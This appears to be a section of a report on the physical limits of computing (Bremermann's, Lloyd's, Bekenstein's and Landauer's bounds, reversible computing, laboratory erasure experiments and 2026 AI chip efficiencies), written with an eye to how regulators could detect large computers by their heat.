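The energy in this formula is the energy the machine uses to flip its bits, normally a tiny fraction of mc². *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (Frank and Knight, 1997) gives the example of a single electron held one volt above its lowest energy, which can change state at most about 10^15 times per second. Processors run at a few billion cycles per second, so even this stricter limit would allow switching speed to increase by a factor of several hundred thousand.

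### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop", could do if it reached every physical limit at once. It would perform the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second given above. Dividing the work among more processors does not change this total, because each processor gets less energy and runs proportionally more slowly.

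The maximum entropy of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer determines its maximum memory, because both grow with the logarithm of the number of possible states. Lloyd estimated the maximum entropy by treating the computer's contents as pure radiation, which holds more entropy than ordinary matter of the same energy. The radiation, which Lloyd says would look like a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang, would have a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and could store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

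Each bit in this machine would flip about 10^19 times per second. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time every bit would flip some ten billion times. The machine would therefore have to run a huge number of separate calculations in parallel.

Errors would be the biggest problem, because the machine can get rid of wrong values only by radiating entropy from its surface. If the surface glows at the temperature of the memory, Lloyd finds that fewer than one operation in 10^10 can go wrong before the machine overheats. At that error rate, it would still take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output, and use the energy equivalent of its own mass several times per nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

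Lloyd also made an estimate for ordinary matter, which would not have to become a fireball like his "ultimate laptop". A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the natural electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. That gives about 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Getting data in and out would be hard, because reading even 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

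Heat is a more serious obstacle. If each of those 10^40 operations erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require the kilogram to shed about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Only an almost perfectly reversible computer could therefore reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005) argue in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* that gravity lowers Lloyd's larger figure. They start from the idea that a clock can be made more accurate only by making it heavier, until it collapses into a black hole. Since no clock is perfect, quantum states gradually blur and errors accumulate. They calculate that this reduces the ultimate laptop to about 10^47 operations per second, or 10^42 if it puts all its energy into one operation at a time. Their correction doesn't change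 the figure of 10^40 for ordinary matter if the machine works in parallel. It relies on ideas about quantum gravity, for which there is no established theory.

### How much information a region can hold

Lloyd's estimate of memory assumes a particular kind of content, namely radiation. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit by considering black holes. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world. The black hole's own entropy, which is proportional to the area of its surface, has to grow by at least as much, or the second law of thermodynamics would fail. Since the growth depends on the object's mass and size, those two quantities must also limit the entropy the object could have held. For an object of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the limit is

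bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's bound is about 10^42 bits, a hundred billion times more than Lloyd's radiation could hold. The bound is so loose for ordinary objects that it has no bearing on hardware design. Frank and Knight calculate that, at the density of water, it would allow more than a million bits in a region the width of an atom.

The bound provides another route to Bremermann's result. A signal needs a time of roughly R/c to leave a region of radius R. Dividing the maximum number of bits by this time cancels R and gives a maximum rate proportional to energy alone. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, note this connection and say that Bremermann's work, despite heavy criticism, "has been vindicated to some extent". Their verdict concerns how fast a system can communicate.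 They deliberately left out computation because they thought physicists did not yet understand well enough how an elementary step of computing relates to storing and sending information.

### Whether energy limits speed at all

The Margolus–Levitin limit applies to changes between fully distinguishable states. Treating it as a limit on computing assumes that each step of a program makes one such change. Stephen Jordan, a physicist then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed that a quantum computer can compute without making such a change at every step.

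*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan 2017) describes a machine that uses a row of quantum bits (qubits) as a clock. A marker at position 500 in the row means the machine has carried out the first 500 steps. Quantum mechanics allows the marker to be spread over many positions at once, like a broad wave.

1. The designer adds a long run of dummy steps, which do nothing, before and after the real program.
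2. The machine starts with the whole wave in the first run of dummy steps, so none of the real program has happened yet.
3. The wave drifts along the row, past all the real steps and into the dummy steps at the end.
4. Wherever a measurement then finds the marker, the program has finished and the answer is ready.

The wave is about as wide as the program is long. It barely changes from one moment to the next, and it passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many steps the program has. A broad, smooth wave also needs very little energy, so the ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to the number of steps, without limit. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the steps still happen in the right order. In Jordan's worked example, which adds a dummy run twice as long as the program at each end, the machine produces the right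 answer at least 88% of the time.

Neither of Jordan's designs is infinitely fast. In the first, longer programs run more slowly, but their energy falls faster than their speed. In the second, the speed stays constant while the spread in energy shrinks.

The drawback is that the clock needs a qubit for every step, including the dummy ones. Running 10^26 steps in one piece would take about 5 × 10^26 clock qubits, which would have a mass of around 50 kilograms at one qubit per nucleus. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that a limit needs another assumption, such as how densely qubits can be packed or how fast signals can travel.

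In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017), Nikolai Sinitsyn reached a similar conclusion with a much smaller device. The device reads a long string of 0s and 1s and tracks the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by a fixed number. A conventional memory has to flip at least one bit completely for each 1, and each flip requires a minimum energy. A single qubit can instead turn by a small fraction of a flip each time, because only its final position matters. If it turns by 1/n of a flip, it needs n times less energy at the same speed, or runs n times faster at the same energy. Replacing the qubit with an ordinary classical spin removes the advantage.

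Norman Margolus, who co-discovered the 1998 limit, replied to this type of argument in *The maximum distinctness of physical systems* (2021). A fast computer needs small parts close together, or its signals take too long to travel between them. Confining a signal to a small space requires momentum, and therefore energy. Spreading the computation out in time, as Jordan does, blurs the signals along their direction of travel but leaves them just as narrow sideways, so a minimum energy per step remains.

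Jordan and Margolus disagree less than they seem to, because Jordan says that a limit on speed requires an assumption about size or signal travel, and Margolus supplies one. If Margolus is right, something like Bremermann's limit holds for any machine that has to fit into ordinary space. Neither argument affects the hardware that trains AI models, which makes a full, distinguishable change each time it switches and uses far more energy than either author's minimum.

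### From a limit per kilogram to a limit per litre

Bremermann's limit is proportional to energy, or to mass if the machine could use all of its mass as energy, and does not depend on volume. Lloyd illustrates this by imagining his one-kilogram computer compressed into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The computer would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, although its memory would shrink to about 4 × 10^16 bits and the black hole would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds.

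A limit per volume depends on an assumed maximum density. Earley writes this limit as Vρc²/h, where V is the volume and ρ is the greatest density the technology allows. A cubic centimetre at the density of water has a mass of one gram, so by Bremermann's formula it could process 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second. A denser material could process proportionally more. Lloyd's method for ordinary matter gives about 10^37 operations per second for one gram.

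Gravity sets a maximum density that does not depend on technology, because anything too dense collapses into a black hole. Stephen Hsu combined this with the Margolus–Levitin limit in *Physical limits on information processing*. The most energy a region can hold without collapsing is proportional to its width, so the maximum rate of operations also grows with width, or the cube root of the volume. For a one-centimetre region, the maximum is roughly 10^76 operations per second. A ball of that size on the verge of collapse would have more than half the mass of the Earth. Gennady Gorelik's *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) similarly argues that Bremermann's formula needs correcting for gravity, since no operation can take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds.

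The limits for a cubic centimetre therefore range over nearly forty orders of magnitude, depending on how dense the machine can be and how much of its energy can do useful work. None of these limits accounts for heat. Earley points out that the quantum limit treats the computer as a closed system that needs no outside power, whereas a conventional computer needs a continuous supply of energy and has to release it as heat.

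### Heat leaves through the surface

A cube of solid computing hardware with sides of length L has a volume of L³ and a surface area of 6L². If the hardware is the same throughout, doubling L produces eight times as much heat but provides only four times as much surface to carry it away. Beyond some size, the cube has to run more slowly to avoid melting.

To calculate the limit, let φ be the heat flux, the power that cooling can remove from each square centimetre. The cube can then dissipate at most 6L²φ watts. If each operation erases n bits, and each erasure releases the minimum of kT ln 2, the maximum rate is

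rate = 6L²φ / (n kT ln 2)

Frank and Knight put the most heat that ordinary cooling could then remove from a chip at about 100 watts per square centimetre. A one-centimetre cube has a surface of six square centimetres, so it can shed 600 watts. Forethought's low estimate is that an 8-bit operation requires ten erasures, which release 2.9 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature. At 600 watts, the cube could therefore perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second, about 20 million times the peak speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers.

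This machine is extremely fast, but 15 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's method allows for a gram of ordinary matter. Less ideal assumptions lower its speed much further. If each operation took a thousand erasures, and each erasure used the 60 kT that a very reliable conventional switch needs, the cube could manage 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At the 10^13 FLOP/J that Forethought estimated for 8-bit arithmetic on 2025 hardware, it could manage 6 × 10^15, similar to a few H100s.

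The next table applies the ideal figures, with ten erasures per operation at Landauer's limit, to cubes of different sizes.

| Side of cube | Heat it can shed | Operations per second | Operations per second per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 6 W | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1 cm | 600 W | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 10 cm | 60 kW | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 1 m | 6 MW | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^20 |

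Each tenfold increase in width makes the machine a hundred times faster overall but ten times slower per unit of volume. No single figure for "computing per litre" can therefore describe a conventional technology.

Internal fins or folds do not get around this because, as Earley notes, the heat still has to cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine. Flattening the cubic centimetre of hardware into a sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick would give it about 200 square centimetres of surface and let it dissipate 20 kilowatts, 33 times as much as the cube. But a box packed tightly with such sheets is still limited by the surface of the box. Large irreversible computers therefore tend to be thin layers of working hardware with a lot of space for cooling. Earley shows that in a big enough machine, only the equivalent of an outer shell can compute, and the rest has to stay idle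 or serve as memory.

Spreading processors apart also delays the signals between them. Frank and Knight analysed simulations of three-dimensional physical systems, such as weather, in which every part has to exchange data with its neighbours at each step. As the simulated grid gets wider, the processors in an irreversible computer have to sit further apart to stay cool, so each step takes longer. Independent tasks, such as searching for the factors of a large number, can run on machines scattered around the world without this delay.

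Better cooling raises φ. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, designed a system of branching coolant pipes that Frank and Knight rate at 10,000 watts per square centimetre for hardware up to a centimetre thick. This would make the one-centimetre cube a hundred times faster. Frank and Knight also consider coolants that carry one bit of entropy in each atom-sized volume and flow through the machine at a metre per second, which would improve on ordinary cooling by a factor of about 3,000. But pipes have to cross the machine's surface and take up space inside it. For any given cooling technology, the rate still grows with surface area.

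### Why slow reversible machines can be packed more densely

Under the standard theory, reversible operations have no minimum heat release, unlike conventional ones, and in most proposed designs they release less heat the more slowly they run. Michael Frank and Thomas Knight, then both at MIT, worked out how this affects the scaling.

1. Let each operation create an amount of entropy b/t, where t is the time it takes and b is a constant that depends on the device. A good device has a low b.
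2. A device that runs f = 1/t operations per second creates bf of entropy in each, and so bf² per second.
3. A machine with N devices creates Nbf² per second. If its surface has area A and can remove an amount F per unit of area per second, then Nbf² can be at most FA, and the highest sustainable frequency is f = √(FA/Nb).
4. The machine's total rate is N times this, or √(NFA/b).

The number of devices grows with volume, so the total rate of computation grows with √(AV), where A is surface area and V is volume. For a cube of width L, the rate grows as L^2.5 for a reversible machine, compared with L² for an irreversible one. Doubling the width makes a reversible machine about 5.7 times faster and an irreversible machine four times faster.

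In a reversible machine, each device gives off heat in proportion to the square of its speed. At half the speed, each device gives off a quarter of the heat, so the same cooling can support four times as many devices, which together do twice as much work. With a hundred times as many devices at a tenth of the speed, the machine does ten times the work for the same heat. Hardware in the middle of a reversible machine can therefore do useful work, whereas in an irreversible machine it would only add heat that the surface cannot remove.

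The size of the advantage depends heavily on b. Frank and Knight calculated that a stack of about 200 layers of reversible circuits, a fifth of a millimetre thick, would outperform any irreversible machine with the same footprint, ordinary cooling and the best chip technology of the 1990s. To outperform an ideal irreversible machine that worked at Landauer's limit with advanced cooling, a stack of the same circuits would have to be as thick as the inner solar system. Rod logic, a mechanical computer that Drexler proposed and nobody has built, would need a thickness of only about three micrometres.

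By their estimates for rod logic, each device would take up 40 cubic nanometres, so the one-centimetre cube would hold 2.5 × 10^19 of them. With 600 watts of cooling, the formula gives each device a speed of about 11 million operations per second, which is slow compared with present chips. Together the devices would perform 2.7 × 10^26 operations per second. That is about 1,300 times the 2 × 10^23 bit erasures per second that an ideal irreversible cube could perform with the same cooling. This calculation assumes that logic fills the whole cube, leaving no room for power, wiring or coolant.

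Frank and Knight suspected that no design could eliminate heat entirely and so let speed grow with the full volume. The best-known attempt is a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table. Earley reports Bennett's calculation that even the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would create heat. Earley analysed quantum, mechanical and chemical computers and found that none could scale better than √(AV).

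A chemical computer like Bennett's shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose its reactions take a total of R steps per second, forwards and backwards, with a slight bias β towards going forwards. The computer then makes βR net steps per second and releases about 2kTRβ² of heat per second. Halving the bias halves the progress but cuts the heat to a quarter, as in Frank and Knight's formula. If P is the rate at which the machine can remove heat, its maximum net rate is √(PR/2kT). P grows with surface area A and R with volume V, so the maximum rate again grows as √(AV). *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives the same relationship, in which the entropy created by each operation is proportional to the speed.

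Software limits how much of this advantage a machine could use. A reversible operation usually achieves less than an irreversible one, because the program must also undo its intermediate results. For problems that are naturally reversible, such as many physical simulations, Frank and Knight expect the extra work to be a small constant factor. For arbitrary programs, it can be much greater. They estimate that one of Bennett's later methods, which saves memory by repeating work, would make a one-minute job on a processor of the time take about a year. They knew of no general result showing which other problems would run faster on reversible hardware.

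A builder who wanted to avoid attention could use the extra capacity to reduce heat instead of increasing speed. If the rod-logic cube were slowed to 2 × 10^23 operations per second, the rate of the ideal irreversible cube, each device would perform about 8,000 operations per second. By Frank and Knight's formula, the cube's total heat would fall from 600 watts to less than a thousandth of a watt. This assumes that heat stays proportional to the square of the speed even at speeds far below the one Drexler used for his estimate, and that leakage, error correction and the clock that drives the rods add almost no heat.

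Norton's objection to reversible computing, if correct, would rule this out. At his figure of about 3kT per step, the slow cube would give off around 2,600 watts if each device had to dissipate that energy separately. This is more than the irreversible machine it was supposed to replace would give off, and more than the cube's surface could shed. The heat an inspector could expect from the same computation in the same cubic centimetre therefore varies more than a million-fold, depending on how the unresolved argument over fluctuations is settled.

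## Laboratory tests of the limits

Since 2012 physicists have erased single bits in water, air and magnetic films, and in the best experiments the heat released came within a few percent of Landauer's limit. Much of the dispute over fluctuations remains open, because the physicists measured only the energy that passes through the memory, not the energy used by the equipment driving it. Reversible chips are at a much earlier stage, and nobody has come close to testing Bremermann's limit.

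### A glass bead in two laser traps

A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, which had the effect of holding two traps open at once, much like the two valleys in Landauer's model. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. Erasing the bit took three steps.

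1. The researchers dimmed the laser over one second. This lowered the ridge between the traps from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, so that random motion would carry the bead across in about ten seconds instead of fifty minutes.
2. They slid the container sideways at a steadily increasing speed for 5 to 40 seconds, and the moving water pushed the bead towards the left trap.
3. They stopped the container and turned the laser back up.

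The heat from one erasure is too small for a thermometer to detect, so the researchers calculated it from the force on the bead and the distance the bead moved. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second. They repeated each procedure a few hundred times because the heat varied widely from one erasure to the next. Some erasures absorbed heat, which Landauer's limit allows because it applies only to the average.

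Slower erasures released less heat. The average heat fitted A + B/τ, where τ is the time spent pushing the bead. A was 0.72 kT, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.693 kT, and each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. B was about 8 kT-seconds, so a ten-second push released around 1.5 kT, roughly twice the limit.

The bead ended up in the correct trap in at most about 95% of attempts, and the researchers averaged the heat only over these successful erasures. An unreliable erasure has a lower theoretical minimum. In the slowest runs, only about 80% of attempts succeeded, which reduces the minimum to 0.19 kT. The average heat over all attempts in those runs was 0.26 kT, still above that minimum.

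### The same movements without erasure

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure and added a control experiment. They photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, and a computer used electrodes to push it as if it sat in one of two valleys separated by a ridge, updating the force every ten milliseconds. Because the valleys existed only in software, the team could shape the ridge freely and raise it to 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental crossings.

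To erase the bit, the computer lowered the ridge, tilted the valleys to one side, raised the ridge and removed the tilt. The control left out the tilt, so the particle ended up in either valley at random and the number of possible states stayed the same. Each cycle took several seconds or longer. When extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for the erasure and 0.05 ± 0.03 kT for the control. Nearly all the work in the erasure therefore went into reducing two possible states to one.

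An electrical experiment gave a similar result. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes how experimenters moved charge slowly through a resistor and lost much less energy than kT ln 2 as long as they erased no information. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a loss of only 0.01 kT for a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. This supports the idea that a reliable bit, which needs tens of kT to withstand thermal noise, need not lose that energy each time it changes.

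These results are compatible with Norton's argument that every step must dissipate a few kT to succeed reliably. The dissipation he derives occurs in whatever drives the system, and Jun and colleagues deliberately left the computer, camera and lighting out of their total. In a 15-second cycle, their five-milliwatt lighting laser alone emitted more than 10^19 times the energy they measured for the erasure. A test of Norton's claim would have to include a driving mechanism efficient enough for a few kT to be noticeable.

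### Nanomagnets

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2014) tested the principle on something closer to a hard disk than beads in water. The bits were oblong magnets less than 100 nanometres across, each of which could point in either direction along its length. A sideways magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field then pushed every magnet into the "1" state.

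Hong and colleagues measured the magnetisation by reflecting a laser off about 10,000 magnets at once. Plotting magnetisation against each applied field gives a loop whose area is the energy exchanged, and the difference between the two loops' areas is the net loss. At 300 kelvin this averaged 6.1 ± 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per magnet, about twice Landauer's limit. A second set of runs gave 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10^-21 joules. They called their result consistent with the limit within two standard deviations, although the first figure is slightly outside that range. They attributed most of the excess to magnets misaligned by about one degree.

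This experiment was even slower than the others, since a full sweep of the fields took 20 minutes. It also left out the energy lost in the electromagnets, which any practical device would need in some form. The group published a later version in 2016 as *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*.

### Erasing faster

The main practical question is how quickly the energy needed to erase a bit rises as erasure gets faster. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, using a cantilever, a tiny springboard that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second. An electronic controller gives the cantilever two stable positions, one bent each way, which represent the two values of the bit. Erasures lasting about a fifth of a second came within 1% of Landauer's limit.

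For moderately slow erasures, the extra energy again followed B/τ, but B was about 0.004 kT-seconds, some 2,000 times smaller than for the bead. An erasure that takes the springboard about 40 milliseconds therefore uses the same extra energy as one that takes the bead 80 seconds.

The formula no longer holds for erasures shorter than about two milliseconds, because the springboard has no time to pass its heat to the air. The researchers trained a neural network on a simulation to find better ways of moving the valleys. For erasures lasting about one vibration, the network's method used a quarter of the energy of the simple procedure. It also failed once in 100 to 1,000 attempts, in conditions where the simple procedure often failed completely.

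That error rate is good for a laboratory memory but far too high for a processor. None of these experiments tests the much higher energies that reliable, fast switching is expected to need.

### Results below the limit

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) used a similar springboard to erase a bit with 78% of the energy Landauer's limit requires. They programmed the controller to switch valleys slightly late, after the springboard had passed the midpoint. Each delayed switch took a little energy out of the springboard and cooled it, as though the surrounding air were colder than it was.

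The controller could do this only because it had stored a record of which valley the springboard came from. Dago and Bellon compare it to Maxwell's demon and conclude that the limit still holds once the controller's memory is included. If the delay were so long that the springboard never changed valley, the measured work would be zero, but clearing the controller's record would take exactly kT ln 2. A real computer would have to clear that record too, so this trick would not reduce its total heat.

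Erasing an uneven memory can also appear to take less energy than the limit allows. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a trapped bead whose two valleys had different shapes, so erasure could take less than kT ln 2. Moving the bead from a narrow valley to a wide one gives it more room, which partly offsets the loss of information. But the machine must then force the bead back into the narrow valley whenever it needs to store the other value.

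### Quantum tests

Quantum versions of these experiments use single atoms, electrons and molecules. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes one that used a trapped ion and another that ran the process in reverse. In the reverse experiment, a device holding a single electron at about 0.1 kelvin turned one bit of information into nearly kT ln 2 of work.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Physics* in 2025, reports a test involving many particles at once. The researchers placed two ultracold clouds of rubidium atoms side by side, close enough for atoms to pass between them. They cut this connection within about two milliseconds and followed what happened for up to 65 milliseconds, by releasing the clouds and photographing the pattern where they overlapped. They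 treated one stretch of the clouds as the "system" and the rest as its surroundings, then compared the system's change in entropy with the energy its surroundings received.

The results agreed with theory. The team tested a generalised equation that relates entropy to energy in any process, but did not erase a bit or measure a minimum energy. Their work therefore supports the physics behind Landauer's limit without showing how efficient a quantum memory could be.

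### A superconducting memory near the limit

In October 2026 several news outlets reported a superconducting memory that could erase a bit using about five times the energy of Landauer's limit. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the stories, appeared in *Nature Communications* on 24 September, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) of the Israeli science site Hayadan.

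The team, led from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick, cooled to 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C). A magnetic field can pass through such a film in narrow threads, each surrounded by a whirl of current called a vortex. Small irregularities in the metal hold a vortex in place. Where two irregularities lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex can sit in either one and store a bit. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth, and a magnetic sensor just above the film tracked the vortex to within about 0.3 nanometres. The researchers used the vortex's lag behind the push to calculate the energy consumed.

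A full cycle used as little as four times Landauer's limit. The vortex always started from a known position and moved there and back, so this was not an erasure. The figure of five times the limit comes from a simulation in which the vortex started in a random position and the current pushed it once, at a frequency of 150 kilohertz. The researchers expect a memory of this kind to work at up to 250 megahertz using about ten times the limit.

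Low energy use trades off against stability. The simulation was based on a pair of spots between which an undisturbed vortex hops at random about 7,000 times a second. A bit stored there would last only a fraction of a millisecond, so a computer would have to keep rewriting it. The most stable pair would hold a bit almost indefinitely but used the most energy.

Fridman and colleagues give the energy in units of the limit at 4.2 kelvin, which is 4 × 10^-23 joules. Five times this is 2 × 10^-22 joules, well below the limit at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would release 71 joules into a warm room for every joule it removed, so the total would be five times the room-temperature limit. With a tenth of the ideal efficiency, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^-19 joules, or 50 times the room-temperature limit, and at 250 megahertz it would be about 100 times. Small laboratory coolers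 often have less than a tenth of the ideal efficiency.

Amir (2026) pointed out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that cooling also reduces the memory's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. With the same refrigerator, the advantage would fall to around 1,400-fold. That would still be a large improvement, but the comparison is between one memory bit and parts of a working chip. An inspector could also look for the refrigerator, which would be much larger than the memory.

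### What the single-bit tests leave out

The table gives each result as a multiple of Landauer's limit at the temperature of the experiment. It also lists the main equipment whose energy the researchers did not count.

| Experiment | Time per erasure | Energy (limit = 1) | Equipment not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues, bead | 5 to 40 s, extrapolated | 1.04 | Laser, camera, moving stage |
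| Jun and colleagues, feedback trap | Several seconds or more, extrapolated | 1.02 ± 0.04 | Computer, camera, lighting |
| Hong and colleagues, nanomagnets | 20 minutes | 2.1 ± 0.5 and 1.5 ± 0.3 | Electromagnets |
| Barros and colleagues, springboard | About 0.2 s | 1.00 ± 0.01 | Controller, position sensor |
| Fridman and colleagues, vortex (simulated) | About 2 microseconds | About 5 | Refrigerator, current source, sensor |

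A processor would also need wires to carry bits between its parts, a clock to coordinate them, and memory for the program and data. None of these experiments connects one bit to another, so they cannot show how much energy a whole processor would need.

Operating this slowly would also need an enormous number of parts. At Forethought's low estimate of ten erasures per operation, a run of 10^26 operations involves 10^27 erasures. If each erasure takes a fifth of a second, finishing the run in 100 days would require about 2 × 10^19 springboards.

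### Ice River, a reversible test chip

Vaire Computing, a London company, is trying to save energy in complete circuits by making them reversible. Its co-founder Hannah Earley and its employee Michael Frank are theorists whose work supports the case for reversible computing. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation when the company tested it in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

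A conventional chip represents a 1 by charging a small capacitance C to a voltage V. Connecting it suddenly to the power supply wastes ½CV² as heat, and discharging it to represent a 0 wastes the same amount. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time T, the loss is roughly CV² × RC/T, where R is the resistance of the circuit. Doubling the time halves the loss, much as in Frank and Knight's model. Ice River uses reversible logic and changes the voltage gradually with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, so that energy returning from one operation can help power the next.

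Vaire reports recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit. The recovery factor is the energy a circuit would lose if it discarded its charge every cycle, as conventional circuits do, divided by the energy it actually loses. The adder therefore lost 1/1.41, or 71%, of the conventional amount, which matches the reported saving of about 30%. The capacitor array saved about 44%, but it did no computing.

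These savings still leave chips far from Landauer's limit. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in computers at about 1,000 kT. A recovery factor of 1.41 would reduce that to about 700 kT, which is still about a thousand times the limit. Ice River shows that a chip can reuse some of its energy, but it does not test the very low losses that would make a powerful computer hard to detect by its heat.

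An earlier simulation showed a higher energy saving of 50%, but it modeled only the resonator (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show*). Kahn also notes that MIT researchers built working reversible chips in the 1990s, but that extra components and longer circuit paths used up some of the energy they saved. According to Frank, Ice River was the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonator.

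Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because gradual switching is slow. Vaire could compensate by packing more circuits together, but that would make the chips more expensive.

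A conventional fab made Ice River with a 22-nanometre CMOS process, the general transistor technology used in nearly all current chips, so chip tracking could cover its successors too. Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple. She said work on a second chip would focus on the logic, with the aim of competing with conventional designs on speed, power and size.

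### How far experiments are from Bremermann's limit

The single-bit experiments ran far below Bremermann's limit. The Lyon bead had a mass of about 8 × 10^-15 kilograms, for which the limit is around 10^36 bits per second. Erasing one bit took at least several seconds, which is about 37 orders of magnitude slower than the limit.

A single qubit can run at the maximum speed for the energy it uses, even though no whole object comes close to the limit for its mass. When a steady driving field flips a qubit from 0 to 1, as in simple quantum gates, the qubit is in an equal superposition of two energy levels and flips in exactly Margolus and Levitin's minimum time.

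The energy gap between a qubit's two levels is tiny compared with the energy in the qubit's mass. A qubit made of one rubidium atom that flips in ten nanoseconds is about 2 × 10^17 times slower than Bremermann's limit for that atom. The lasers or microwave equipment that drive the qubit add far more mass and energy.

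## How far present chips are from the limits

The best AI chips of 2026 would have to become roughly 130 to 240 times more energy-efficient to reach the main published estimate of their technology's limit. Landauer's limit is about three million times their present efficiency on the most generous assumptions. The smaller gap matters more to a regulator for now, because chips that closed it would still be made in fabs.

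### The chips now on sale

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, draws 700 watts at full speed, which gives an efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP/J. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed only one chip with a higher 16-bit efficiency, Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

The table compares the H100 with newer chips. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 flagship, come from Nvidia's data sheet. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives the Maia chip's power, and heise online's *Microsoft Azure* gives the exact speeds of the Maia and its Google and Amazon rivals, and estimates the rivals' power. The speeds of AMD's MI455X come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

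| Chip | Power | 16-bit FLOP/J | 4-bit FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | No 4-bit mode |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 W (estimate) | 1.0 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 W (estimate) | 2.3 × 10^12 | None listed |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 W | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| AMD MI455X | 2,000 W (assumed) | 2.5 × 10^12 | 2.0 × 10^13 |

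AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2 kilowatts, in which case the figures in the last row are slightly too high. Rubin's figures may also be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial source saying Nvidia raised the power rating to 2.3 kilowatts, which would cut Rubin's 16-bit efficiency to 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

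These are all peak speeds for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip performs every operation counted. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Rubin's headline figure of 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second is sparse, and its dense figure is 35 × 10^15.

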